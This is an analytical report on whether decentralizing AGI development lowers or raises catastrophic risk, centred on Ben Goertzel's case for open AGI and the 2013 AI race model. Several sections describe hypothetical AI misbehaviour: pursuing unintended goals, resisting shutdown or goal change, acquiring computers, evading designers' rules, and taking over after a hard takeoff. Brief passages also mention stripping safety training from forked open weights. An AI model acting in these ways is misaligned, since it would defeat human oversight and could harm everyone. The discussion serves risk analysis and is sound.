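# Whether decentralizing AGI development lowers or raises catastrophic risk

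## What decentralizing AGI means and which catastrophes are at stake

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Decentralizing AGI means spreading its development, possession or control among many independent parties instead of leaving it with one company, government or person. Since about 2010, some of the people who want to build AGI have argued that decentralizing it is the safest course, because they most fear a small group owning the technology and using it to rule everyone else. Many AI safety researchers reply that each additional party with AGI might misuse it or make a fatal mistake, and that many developers are harder to stop than one.

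Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found disagreement about openness both within the AI safety community and outside it. Many people feared one organization deciding what values an AGI should have, and many others feared what would happen once anyone could download its code. Krakovna thought both fears reasonable and expected some compromise between openness and secrecy.

Both camps grew out of the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, whose members hoped to use technology to extend human life and intelligence far beyond their present limits. Many of them met on the Extropians mailing list. The members named in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both later warned about superhuman AI, and Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, who worked on digital money without a central bank. By September 1998, Finney and the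 economist Robin Hanson were discussing on the list how soon machines might carry progress beyond human understanding (Finney, 1998).

### Four things that people call decentralization

AI companies often promise to "democratise" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) showed in *Democratising AI* that this could mean wider use, wider participation in development, shared profits or shared decisions, and that commentators talked past one another as a result. "Decentralize" also has several meanings, which causes the same confusion.

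Decentralization sometimes refers to how many organizations can build the most capable AI systems of their day. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is about this kind of decentralization, specifically whether Western countries would do better with one merged project or several competing ones.

Openness concerns what a developer shares with outsiders, which may be research papers, code or the trained model itself. The core of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A developer who releases open weights lets anyone with suitable hardware download the model, run it, alter it or fork it (run a separate copy for their own purposes). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use, through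 models that customers can reach only over the internet, to models released with their weights, training data and code. A company can cut off a customer's internet access to a model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

A developer can also publish some parts of a system and withhold others. Krakovna suggested publishing an AGI's objective function, the code that specifies its goal, while withholding the optimization code that makes it good at achieving that goal. The public could then inspect the goal without being able to run the AGI.

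Decentralization can also refer to where the computation runs. Leading developers train their models in very large data centres, and many plans for governing AI depend on this, since a government can find a building full of specialized chips and regulate its owner. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) treats decentralized compute, in which scattered machines share the work, as one of several technologies that would undermine such plans. However, a company could spread a training run over a dozen of its own sites and keep sole control of the resulting model.

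The remaining question is who governs the system. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) reserves the word "democratic" for AI that people have shaped or controlled through collective decisions, with some kind of equality among participants, and distinguishes this from AI that is merely open and accessible. Shared governance could even reduce openness, since, as Seger and colleagues point out, a public with a real say might choose to restrict access to certain systems.

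AI development can be decentralized in one respect and centralized in another. Meta put Llama 4's weights online in 2025 for anyone who accepted the licence, but Meta alone had decided what to build, and it wrote the licence terms and kept the training code to itself. An industry of ten rival companies that each kept their code, weights and research secret would be decentralized by number of projects, yet outsiders would have no access to any of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this in 2025 with GPT-5 and Claude 4, which customers could use only through interfaces the companies controlled. BLOOM, by contrast, was a single project in which more than a thousand volunteers around the world built a language model in a year.

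### Four kinds of catastrophe

There is no standard list of AI catastrophes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 survey, compares published lists and finds the categories "fairly subjective". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into malicious use, AI race, organizational accidents and rogue AIs. Its malicious use category includes both attacks by individuals and domination by a government or company. This report separates those two because spreading AI may well make one more likely and the other less likely. The four catastrophes considered here are loss of control to the AI, deliberate misuse, seizure of power by a few, and war or recklessness caused by rivalry. Laboratory accidents are not listed separately because they could start any of the four.

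Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's command, with no clear way to regain control. The underlying difficulty is the control problem, which *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) defines as how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. Training rewards behaviour, so designers cannot be sure what goal the system has learned. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

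An AI could cause a catastrophe by undermining human control, but only if it had the ability to do so, a propensity to use that ability, and a position that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Speed also matters, because in a hard takeoff AI would jump from modest to vastly superhuman ability too fast for others to respond, and its designers might get no second chance to solve the control problem.

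Deliberate misuse needs only a person or group with bad intentions and a capable enough system. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could supply the expertise that such groups lack. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number. The concern is proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. A well-meaning team can also spread such a capability by publishing a model that every other team considered too dangerous to release.

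Critics of decentralization worry about how many actors hold a destructive capability, because each additional holder raises the chance that someone will use it. Suppose each holder has an independent chance *p* of using it in a given year. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is about 1 percent with ten holders and 63 percent with a thousand. These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out anyone who might detect an attack, prevent it or limit the harm.

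How much those defenders can do depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to do harm with a technology compared with preventing or repairing that harm. In biology, the attacker seems to have the advantage. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the omicron variant of the coronavirus had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe a hundred days after scientists detected and sequenced it. The balance is less clear in computer security, where Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The effect of a release also depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it.

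Seizure of power is misuse from above. Dictators have always needed many willing officials to watch and police everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. It could also keep operating after the dictator's death, which has often been when a regime fell. Hendrycks and colleagues add that fear of misuse from below might lead to tyranny, because a government that wanted to keep AI away from terrorists could restrict it to a trusted minority and expand surveillance. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that several parties share the most advanced systems and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers.

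In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overrule. A singleton could prevent arms races and solve other global coordination problems. But if it went bad, no other state would be left to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants. The alternative is a multipolar world, which has several independent centres of power, none able to dominate the rest.

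The characteristic danger in a multipolar world is rivalry, which can lead to catastrophe without anyone intending it. Companies that fear falling behind may cut back on safety work. Armies may hand decisions to AI, and an accident may then escalate before any human can intervene. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, stresses that each side's conduct influences how likely its adversary is to race. Two competitors are enough for a race, so merging every company in one country into a single project does not end it if another country has its own project.

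### Where the two sides part

The table gives the usual expectations of each side. Many people hold only some of them.

| Catastrophe | What advocates of decentralization expect | What critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Lower risk: more outsiders look for flaws, and other AIs can contain one that fails | Higher risk: more developers can make the fatal mistake, and none can afford to pause |
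| Deliberate misuse | Lower or little changed, if defenders gain as much as attackers; some concede that it rises | Higher risk: one malicious or careless holder is enough |
| Seizure of power by a few | Much lower risk | Lower risk, though perhaps not by much |
| War or recklessness from rivalry | Little changed or lower: competitors also compete on safety, and one giant project would alarm foreign rivals | Higher risk: more racers, and more parties who must agree on safety standards |

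The sides come closest to agreeing about the risk that someone seizes power, and advocates of decentralization concede points on other risks. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single AGI project, grants that decentralized development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* defends a world with several AI powers but includes proliferation and instability among its risks.

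Part of what remains is a disagreement about which catastrophe is likelier. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and objects all the same to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier. One can agree with the critics about what decentralization does and reject their conclusion. Take two people who both believe that it would halve the risk of a seizure of power and double the risk of catastrophic misuse. The first puts these risks, under a single project, at 10 and 2 percent. Decentralization changes them to 5 and 4, so the sum falls from 12 to 9, and the first person favours it. The second starts from 2 and 10 percent. For that person the risks become 1 and 20, the sum rises from 12 to 21, and decentralization looks like a terrible idea. (The numbers are made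 up, and adding them ignores the chance that both things happen.)

The other part is about cause and effect, because many people would dispute the halving and the doubling. Misuse does not double if the new defenders offset the new attackers. Several AIs of similar strength might hold one another in check, or they might all be copies with the same flaw. More companies might cut more corners, or they might scrutinize one another's systems more. Forethought found both the relative size of the risks and the direction of several of the effects unclear.

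Expectations about takeoff speed affect all of this. After a hard takeoff, the number of projects that existed a month earlier may hardly affect the distribution of power, since the leader could use its advantage to stop the others from catching up. Bostrom described this in 2005 as a plausible route to a singleton. Someone who expects a hard takeoff therefore has reason to care most about how careful the leading project is and how long it can wait without being overtaken. If AI improves gradually, rivals have time to copy and respond, so a decentralized start is more likely to last.

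## Ben Goertzel's case for open AGI, from 2010 to 2026

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has tried to build AGI since the 1990s, expects AI to improve gradually. In 2010 he wanted AGI developers to publish their code, so decentralization meant open-source development. By 2026 he wanted AGI to run on ordinary computers, in a network that nobody owns and that its participants govern together. He changed the plan partly because anyone who can download an AGI can also alter it and run it alone.

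Goertzel's early opponents worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Singularity is the hypothetical moment when machines smarter than people transform the world. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in 2000 to persuade the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about making it safe. In 2008 the Institute and Novamente, another of Goertzel's companies, funded the start of OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, and Goertzel became the Institute's director of research. After its leadership changed, the Institute dropped OpenCog.

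### The "Scary Idea"

In 2010, supporters of the Singularity Institute filled the comments under one of Goertzel's blog posts with warnings that OpenCog might kill everyone. One compared building AGI without complete certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel (2010) replied that October in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

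He had found no written argument for this, so he pieced one together from conversations:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
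4. A hard takeoff from anything other than a provably friendly design would probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion follows from these premises, but he doubted most of them. He found the claim about random minds plausible but irrelevant, since nobody proposes to build a random mind. He took the variety of human values, and their changes throughout history, as a sign that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no firm view on how a hard takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would end, and hoped to learn more from experiments with simpler systems.

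Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on an account of physics that might later turn out to be wrong, and on a mathematical definition of safety that nobody has. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might lead to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

He proposed instead to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. People could then decide, with much better knowledge, whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an AI to guard against dangerous technology. He argued that waiting for a proof would also do harm, because people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure.

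This plan is safe only if the early systems stay weak enough to study, so it depends on the gradual takeoff that Goertzel expected. He took hard takeoff less seriously than the danger that "nasty humans" would turn early AGIs into weapons and cause enormous harm. Such people might also rush to build a superhuman AGI that then did harm of its own accord. Publishing every system along the way would help them do either, and Goertzel suggested no specific protection against this.

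### The Institute's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in writing in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). They agreed that AGI was likely within the century, that it might destroy humanity, and that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, but they disagreed about the Scary Idea. Goertzel recalled that Anna Salamon of the Institute had told his students in 2010 that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he pressed her, she argued only that there was some risk and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

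Goertzel asked the Institute to withdraw the claim, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the view and write such an argument for whatever he still believed.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discuss Bostrom's thesis that certain intermediate aims are useful for many different final goals. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers, and if nobody could switch it off or change its goal. Its designers might add rules against taking over computers, but Muehlhauser expected a superhuman AI to find ways around any rule that obstructed its goal. He argued that such an AI would almost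 certainly pursue something other than what people want, because human wishes are complicated and nobody can state them precisely.

Goertzel objected that even if an aim is useful for many goals, the AIs people actually build may not adopt it. He thought that Bostrom's conclusion required something like natural selection among AIs. He also thought that intelligence and goals influence each other in practice, so a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as calculating pi. One reader pointed out that many people happily devote themselves to pi. Goertzel wrote that for both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition", and admitted that he could not prove his own hopes for OpenCog either.

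If the Institute was right that almost any team that built AGI without a theory of friendliness would destroy the world, publishing code would increase the danger by helping more teams succeed. If Goertzel was right that people could correct most early failures, published code would help them find the faults. A hard takeoff, however, would leave no time for corrections. In Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell took the Institute's work to be relevant only if a hard takeoff happened much as the Institute imagined.

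Goertzel ended the dialogue by observing that in democratic societies a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. He was explaining why the Institute would not stop OpenCog. His observation also supports the critics' fear of having many developers, because the team most confident of its own safety can go ahead whatever everyone else thinks.

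### Whether shared code helps the careful or the careless

Goertzel and Pitt gave the fullest version of Goertzel's early case for openness in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), though they presented it as an intuition with serious arguments against it. They distrusted any self-appointed elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. They also expected outsiders to find flaws that a closed team would miss, citing the programmers' saying "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In their view, secrecy would not reliably keep AGI out of the wrong hands, because someone might corrupt a closed group's leaders or seize its work by force, or a member might defect. They reported that by then the Institute preferred closed development.

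Goertzel and Pitt granted that terrorists could fork an open-source AGI. However, much dangerous knowledge is already public, and terrorist groups make little use of it. Goertzel and Pitt suggested that people who join such groups seldom have the skill to turn published science into working technology, but they admitted that nobody knew how much safety this provided. This lack of skill would probably provide less safety against AGI than against earlier technologies, because running finished software takes much less skill than building a weapon from a scientific paper, and an AGI could supply the expertise that the group lacked.

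On internet forums that followed the Institute's work, people argued about the same problem. One advocate of sharing wanted well-meaning developers to form a large cooperative network. Because giving away valuable code is a sacrifice, a team that did so would show others it could be trusted, while secretive teams would look selfish and lose everyone's help. Secretive teams could still use the published code, but would compete against a much larger group. The advocate also thought secrecy was hopeless for most of the technology, because software that learns patterns from data would soon be in every phone.

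Opponents answered that a malicious team could take everything the others published and add secret work of its own. Some were more afraid of well-meaning teams, since a tyrant might rule the Earth for a while, but idealists who made a mistake could fix the wrong goals for the whole future. Another objection was that once many teams had nearly finished code, each could decide for itself when to launch it, and the hastiest would win. Suppose that three teams would spend 24, 12 and 3 months on safety checks. If only the most careful team has the code, the AGI starts after 24 months. If all three have it, the first AGI starts after 3 months, and a fourth team could only bring the date forward or leave it unchanged. (The numbers are invented.)

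The argument for open development is strongest early on, when a project still needs years of shared effort and a team without allies would fall behind. It fails near the end, when the published code is almost complete and a careless team can finish it without help.

Goertzel and Pitt did not think governments could stop AGI development by banning it. They argued that before an "AGI Sputnik moment", a breakthrough that convinced the public that AGI was near, regulators could not separate AGI research from useful everyday AI. After it, the benefits of AGI would be so obvious that some countries would continue the research despite a ban. A secret AGI project would be harder to detect than a nuclear test, and a ban that only responsible countries obeyed would leave the work to others.

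Six of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals concern how to raise an AGI. They wanted developers to equip it to learn ethics, teach it in stages, give it stable goals, keep its early self-improvement slow, connect it closely to the internet and its users, and help people with opposed views agree on the values it should have. The other three have more to do with who develops AGI and when. Goertzel and Pitt wanted a community of AGIs that could correct any member that went wrong, though they conceded that this "is no protection against a single member undergoing a 'hard takeoff'". They also wanted theories of AI ethics to advance together with the software, and they wanted AGI soon, because the same design would improve more slowly on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022, giving people more time to notice mistakes.

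### The AI Nanny

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, September 2011) had described an AI that fits poorly with this community of AGIs. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that could interfere with its work, and avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing these goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence, and it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) presented the idea to philosophers as a way to delay the Singularity until people knew how to make it go well.

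Goertzel reasoned that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill, while human authorities find it harder to keep watch. He thought an AI guardian with limited intelligence should be much easier to build than a self-improving AI that reliably stays friendly. Because he considered a permanent brake on technology undesirable, he argued that the guardian should rule only temporarily.

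The AI Nanny would be a singleton, a single system that would watch everyone and overrule every other AI developer. Advocates of decentralization fear this kind of power most. Goertzel called the idea odious but compared it to government, which he considered both odious and necessary. He accepted that either one party would have to install the AI Nanny without asking the rest of the world, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they did. He wanted many people to share in building it through an open, international and democratic project, because that would make it harder for the builders to hide a command that made the system obey only them.

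The premise that small groups can do more and more damage is also one of the main arguments against open AGI. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to keep AGI code secret at least until the guardian is in place. Goertzel and Pitt warned that with open code, one team might be building an AI Nanny while another hurried to launch a self-improving AGI from a fork of the same code.

Muehlhauser thought that the AI Nanny deserved several papers, but he and Salamon doubted that it was a short cut. According to a wiki entry, *Nanny AI*, they suggested that building a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. Goertzel replied that an AI Nanny would not need to modify itself radically, so its designers could avoid the problem of keeping its goals stable through such changes. Muehlhauser expected advanced AIs to improve themselves anyway, because greater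 ability helps with almost any goal. Even without self-improvement, a system with power over the whole world would have to interpret its goals correctly from the start. Goertzel answered only "Oops" to the possibility that someone might notice a fatal flaw after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

### The seven conditions of 2026

Goertzel returned to the case for openness in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that an AGI with thousands or millions of contributors was less likely to have narrow, destructive goals than one with a single owner. He called decentralized development "technically safer", for reasons similar to why open-source software is often safer than closed software. He feared that alarm about AGI would drive development underground or lead to rules that gave a small elite control.

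The following year, Goertzel responded to the leading AI companies in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*. As he described their positions, Anthropic wanted developers to be able to slow down or pause together and to check that others had really stopped. OpenAI wanted the United States to stay ahead and defensive uses of AI to grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel argued that each company had focused on a single way to reduce risk, and that seven conditions determine whether open or closed development is safer. He judged the options by whether they avoid catastrophe, because he thought an AGI need not share every human value so long as it never destroys or gravely harms humanity.

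Goertzel's plan uses Hyperon, a system that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and with programs that evolve through trial and selection. It is meant to run on ASI:Chain, a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls it). In 2026 his team was still rolling out ASI:Chain, and Hyperon was not an AGI. Goertzel said only that he was increasingly optimistic about soon outperforming the big companies' language models in some practical ways.

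The first condition, which he calls "chokepoint", is whether AGI needs a giant computing facility that governments could find and regulate, or can run on scattered ordinary computers. Hyperon's learning methods do more of their computation locally, which should suit large networks of such computers. Goertzel concludes that nobody could enforce a pause, so the only real choice is which decentralized system to build. But nobody has built an AGI on ordinary computers, and the leading companies still depend on very large data centres. The chokepoint would disappear only if Hyperon or a similar system succeeded, so Goertzel's own project would help create the situation that he says leaves no alternative to decentralized development.

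Observability is people's ability to tell what a system is doing, whether it has rewritten its own code, and whether someone has copied it. Researchers mostly have to infer a large neural network's goals from its behaviour. In Hyperon, they could read the steps of a logical inference, search the stored knowledge and inspect the evolved programs. Logic-based software does have this advantage, but Hyperon also contains neural networks, and people may be unable to follow millions of steps even if each one is readable. Goertzel and Pitt noted in 2012 that most AGI researchers doubted a fully explicit system could ever reach AGI.

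Goertzel does not claim to know how fast takeoff will be. If it is sudden, whoever reaches AGI first could control the whole future. He expects Hyperon to improve through small changes that people can read as they happen, and he writes that "Legible takeoff is safer takeoff, whatever its speed." But reading the changes helps only if people have time to respond. If takeoff lasted days, participants in a worldwide network would have only that long to notice the danger, agree what to do and act.

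Goertzel regards forkability, or how easily someone can copy the AGI and modify it separately, as the crux. He concedes that ordinary open weights are easy to fork and that anyone who forks them can train away the safety measures, as people have done with many open-weight models. He claims that his network would be different because much of its ability would come from knowledge that all the machines constantly update, many AI programs working together, and participants' reputations. Someone who copied the code would get none of this, just as someone who copied a social media site's software would not get its users. The copy would therefore be weaker than the network, but it might still be strong enough to do great harm.

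Lead-scaling is the question of whether the network's lead over such copies would keep growing as more people joined. Goertzel expects it to, because each participant would add knowledge and speed up improvement. There is no evidence yet that an AGI would work this way. When he criticizes OpenAI, he argues that new capabilities spread to everyone within months, whoever leads. He believes his network could still keep its lead because it would not depend on secrets that a spy could steal, but he admits that a determined, well-resourced adversary, such as a state, might rebuild enough of the network's advantage elsewhere.

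The sixth condition is the offense-defense balance, which Goertzel says depends on how quickly the harm strikes, whether anyone can detect or reverse it, and how far it spreads. He compares a decentralized network to an immune system, with thousands of people looking for threats and sharing fixes. The comparison suits software, where defenders can repair a hacked computer. Goertzel concedes that it may fail for engineered biology, because no one can recall a released virus. He imagines a group using an AGI one tenth as intelligent as the network to design a disease, then hiding in a bunker while most of humanity dies. He doubts that secrecy would protect people much better, since spies and reverse engineers would eventually get the technology out.

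Stewardship concerns whether those in charge want what is good for people and are competent enough to achieve it. Goertzel argues that companies serve their shareholders and states seek dominance, while a network would reflect a mix of its participants' aims. He grants that rich participants can capture a system that gives more votes to those with larger stakes. He hopes to prevent this by giving weight to reputation and setting constitutional limits on what participants can decide, but calls good collective government "a design goal, not a guarantee". Even an honest vote among participants would leave out people who had no part in the network. Many of these people would live in poor countries, and Goertzel worries elsewhere in the essay that AGI will leave those countries behind.

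### Making the network hard to copy

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a remedy for forking that he calls cryptographic laterality. At each point in its reasoning, Hyperon must choose among a vast number of possible next steps, and the component that chooses learns from experience in many fields. Goertzel would split the most valuable part of this component into secret pieces and spread them over many machines. For difficult choices, enough of the machines would compute the answer together by secure multiparty computation, in which each machine uses its piece without revealing it. They would disclose only the next step, so no machine would hold a complete, readable copy. The whole network could then have dangerous abilities without a thief being able to extract enough to be dangerous. Goertzel lists several limits. An attacker could study the network's answers for a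 long time and train an imitation. The component could also be misused by a group of authorized machines, and an attacker with enough fake identities could assemble such a group. One carelessly written log file could expose everything. Protection would also be incomplete early on, before the network had accumulated much protected knowledge, and Goertzel has only begun to work out the mathematics.

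The remedy would also make the system harder to observe, because independent inspectors cannot read the component if no readable copy exists. Goertzel's design includes an audit layer, with records of which machines took part and proofs that reveal selected facts. Inspectors would still know less about this component than about the rest of Hyperon, even though it would have the most influence over how the system reasons.

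### How much depends on Hyperon

The evidence supports Goertzel's account of the dangers better than it supports his solution. People do copy and alter open weights, and rich participants can take control of a shared institution. His solution requires a network of ordinary computers to reach AGI, stay ahead of its copies and defend everyone, which can't be tested yet because the system does not exist.

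His safe outcome also requires five things: AGI must run on ordinary machines, copies must lose most of their power, the network must keep its lead, its defenders must contain attacks, and its participants must govern it well. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each had an 80 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. They are not independent, however, since a failure of Hyperon could undo several at once.

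Goertzel could fairly answer that closed development also needs a good deal of luck, because its safety depends on nobody stealing the AGI, its owner staying benevolent, and less careful rivals not catching up. He claims only that his network is the best bet available. But he compares companies and governments as they are with a network as he hopes it will be. If Hyperon fails, his argument doesn't support publishing the weights of ordinary models instead, because he considers an uncoordinated spread of copies dangerous too.

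The argument changes most if AGI needs giant data centres. Governments could then find the few places capable of building it, and an enforceable pause would at least be possible. A network of home computers and small server farms would fall behind. Decentralization would be a choice again, and its advocates would have to show that it was safer than restricting the data centres.

Much would then depend on whether AGI needed a data centre only for training or also for everyday use. If a finished AGI could run on modest hardware, one leak or release would still spread it widely. Goertzel accepts that secrecy would protect robustly against an engineered disease if AGI required a facility of a certain size and nobody ever found a way to shrink it, but he calls this an extreme hypothetical case. Even a delay of a few years could help, however, if defenders used it to develop vaccines and ways to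 detect new diseases.

The case for openness would remain in such a world, but it would rest more on public scrutiny. Goertzel had joined the AI researcher Bill Hibbard and others in a petition for transparent AI. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) treated the amount of computing the first human-level AI would need as part of the argument over fast and slow takeoff, and hoped to turn public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. People can demand to know what happens inside a giant data centre without each having their own AGI, and they would have more reason to do so because a few owners would hold so much power.

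### What changed between 2010 and 2026

Goertzel's greatest practical worry in 2010 was that malicious people would take early AGIs and misuse them. This was still the hardest problem for his plan in 2026, but his response had changed. In 2012 he and Pitt accepted forking as a risk of openness. They had already compared a possible distributed version of OpenCog to Bitcoin, which works as long as most participants follow the rules, but they had no way to stop someone from taking the code elsewhere. In 2026 he still welcomed people who copied his work to make something good, but he wanted to prevent them from taking the network's most dangerous abilities with them.

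He also became more confident. Goertzel and Pitt had written that nobody could rigorously weigh the benefits of openness against the danger of malicious forks. By 2026 Goertzel called his decentralized architecture the strongest available bet, although the main new support for this was a design rather than a test. He also thought much less time remained. In 2011 he had guessed that an AI Nanny might take a couple of decades, and in 2012 he and Pitt noted that nobody had yet experimented with AI that repeatedly improves itself. By 2026 he believed AGI might be only a few years away, and he saw early signs of self-improvement in his own software and in other developers' coding systems. His 2010 plan to study simple AGIs patiently before deciding what to do next had depended on having more time.

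In his 2026 essays, Goertzel gives the network part of the AI Nanny's role, though he does not revive the Nanny itself. The network could contain a dangerous fork only if, in his words, "everyone's thing" is "more powerful than anyone's thing". If the network succeeded, thousands of people would run the machines and share in the decisions, and no rival could match the AGI they governed. This would be close to a democratic form of what Bostrom calls a singleton.

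## The 2013 model of an AI race and later tests of it

Goertzel's opponents on the forums feared that once several teams had nearly finished an AGI, the hastiest would launch first. They treated each team's haste as fixed, but a careful team may also cut its safety checks because it has rivals, in which case competition makes everyone hastier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model that later work on AI races still uses as its starting point. Decentralization here means the number of teams trying to build the first AGI, and the only catastrophe in the model is a disaster caused by the winner's AI.

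### The rules of the race

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. The losing teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome because those teams never launch an AI.

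The maximum *µ* measures how much ability counts compared with skipping precautions. If *µ* is 10, teams usually differ by several points, and a team that skips every precaution gains only one point. If *µ* is close to 0, all teams are about equally able, so the race depends on which team takes the fewest precautions.

Teams also differ from a single cautious builder because they mind losing. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. Since the scale is relative, a team can have low enmity either because it likes its rivals or because it dreads the disaster. For example, a team that rates its own safe win at +1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −9 has an enmity of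 0.1.

The model assumes that teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams might reach one gradually, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others.

### Why a leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows

Suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability, and call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which gives the second team (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

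*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least *e*. This is the highest safety level at which it still wins the race, and choosing a lower one would add risk without any benefit.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The second team takes no precautions and still narrowly loses. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 percent.

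At full enmity, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team, so the average risk of disaster is 1 minus the average lead. If the teams' capabilities are random points between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The lead is one of these pieces, so the average risk is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), which is 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten. The paper's general formula, for *µ* no greater than *e*, is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), which gives the same figures when *µ* and *e* are both 1.

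In the model, most of the risk comes from adding a second team. A lone team has no competitors, so it would choose full safety and run no risk. Going from one team to two raises the risk by 67 percentage points, while going from two to ten adds only 24. The model is a weaker argument for a single project than these figures suggest, because it assumes that a lone team can make its AI perfectly safe simply by deciding to, which Muehlhauser and his colleagues certainly did not believe. It also counts the outcome as a success if a tyrant wins with a safe AI, so although it can show that competition weakens precautions, it can't be used to compare that danger with the danger of one group seizing power.

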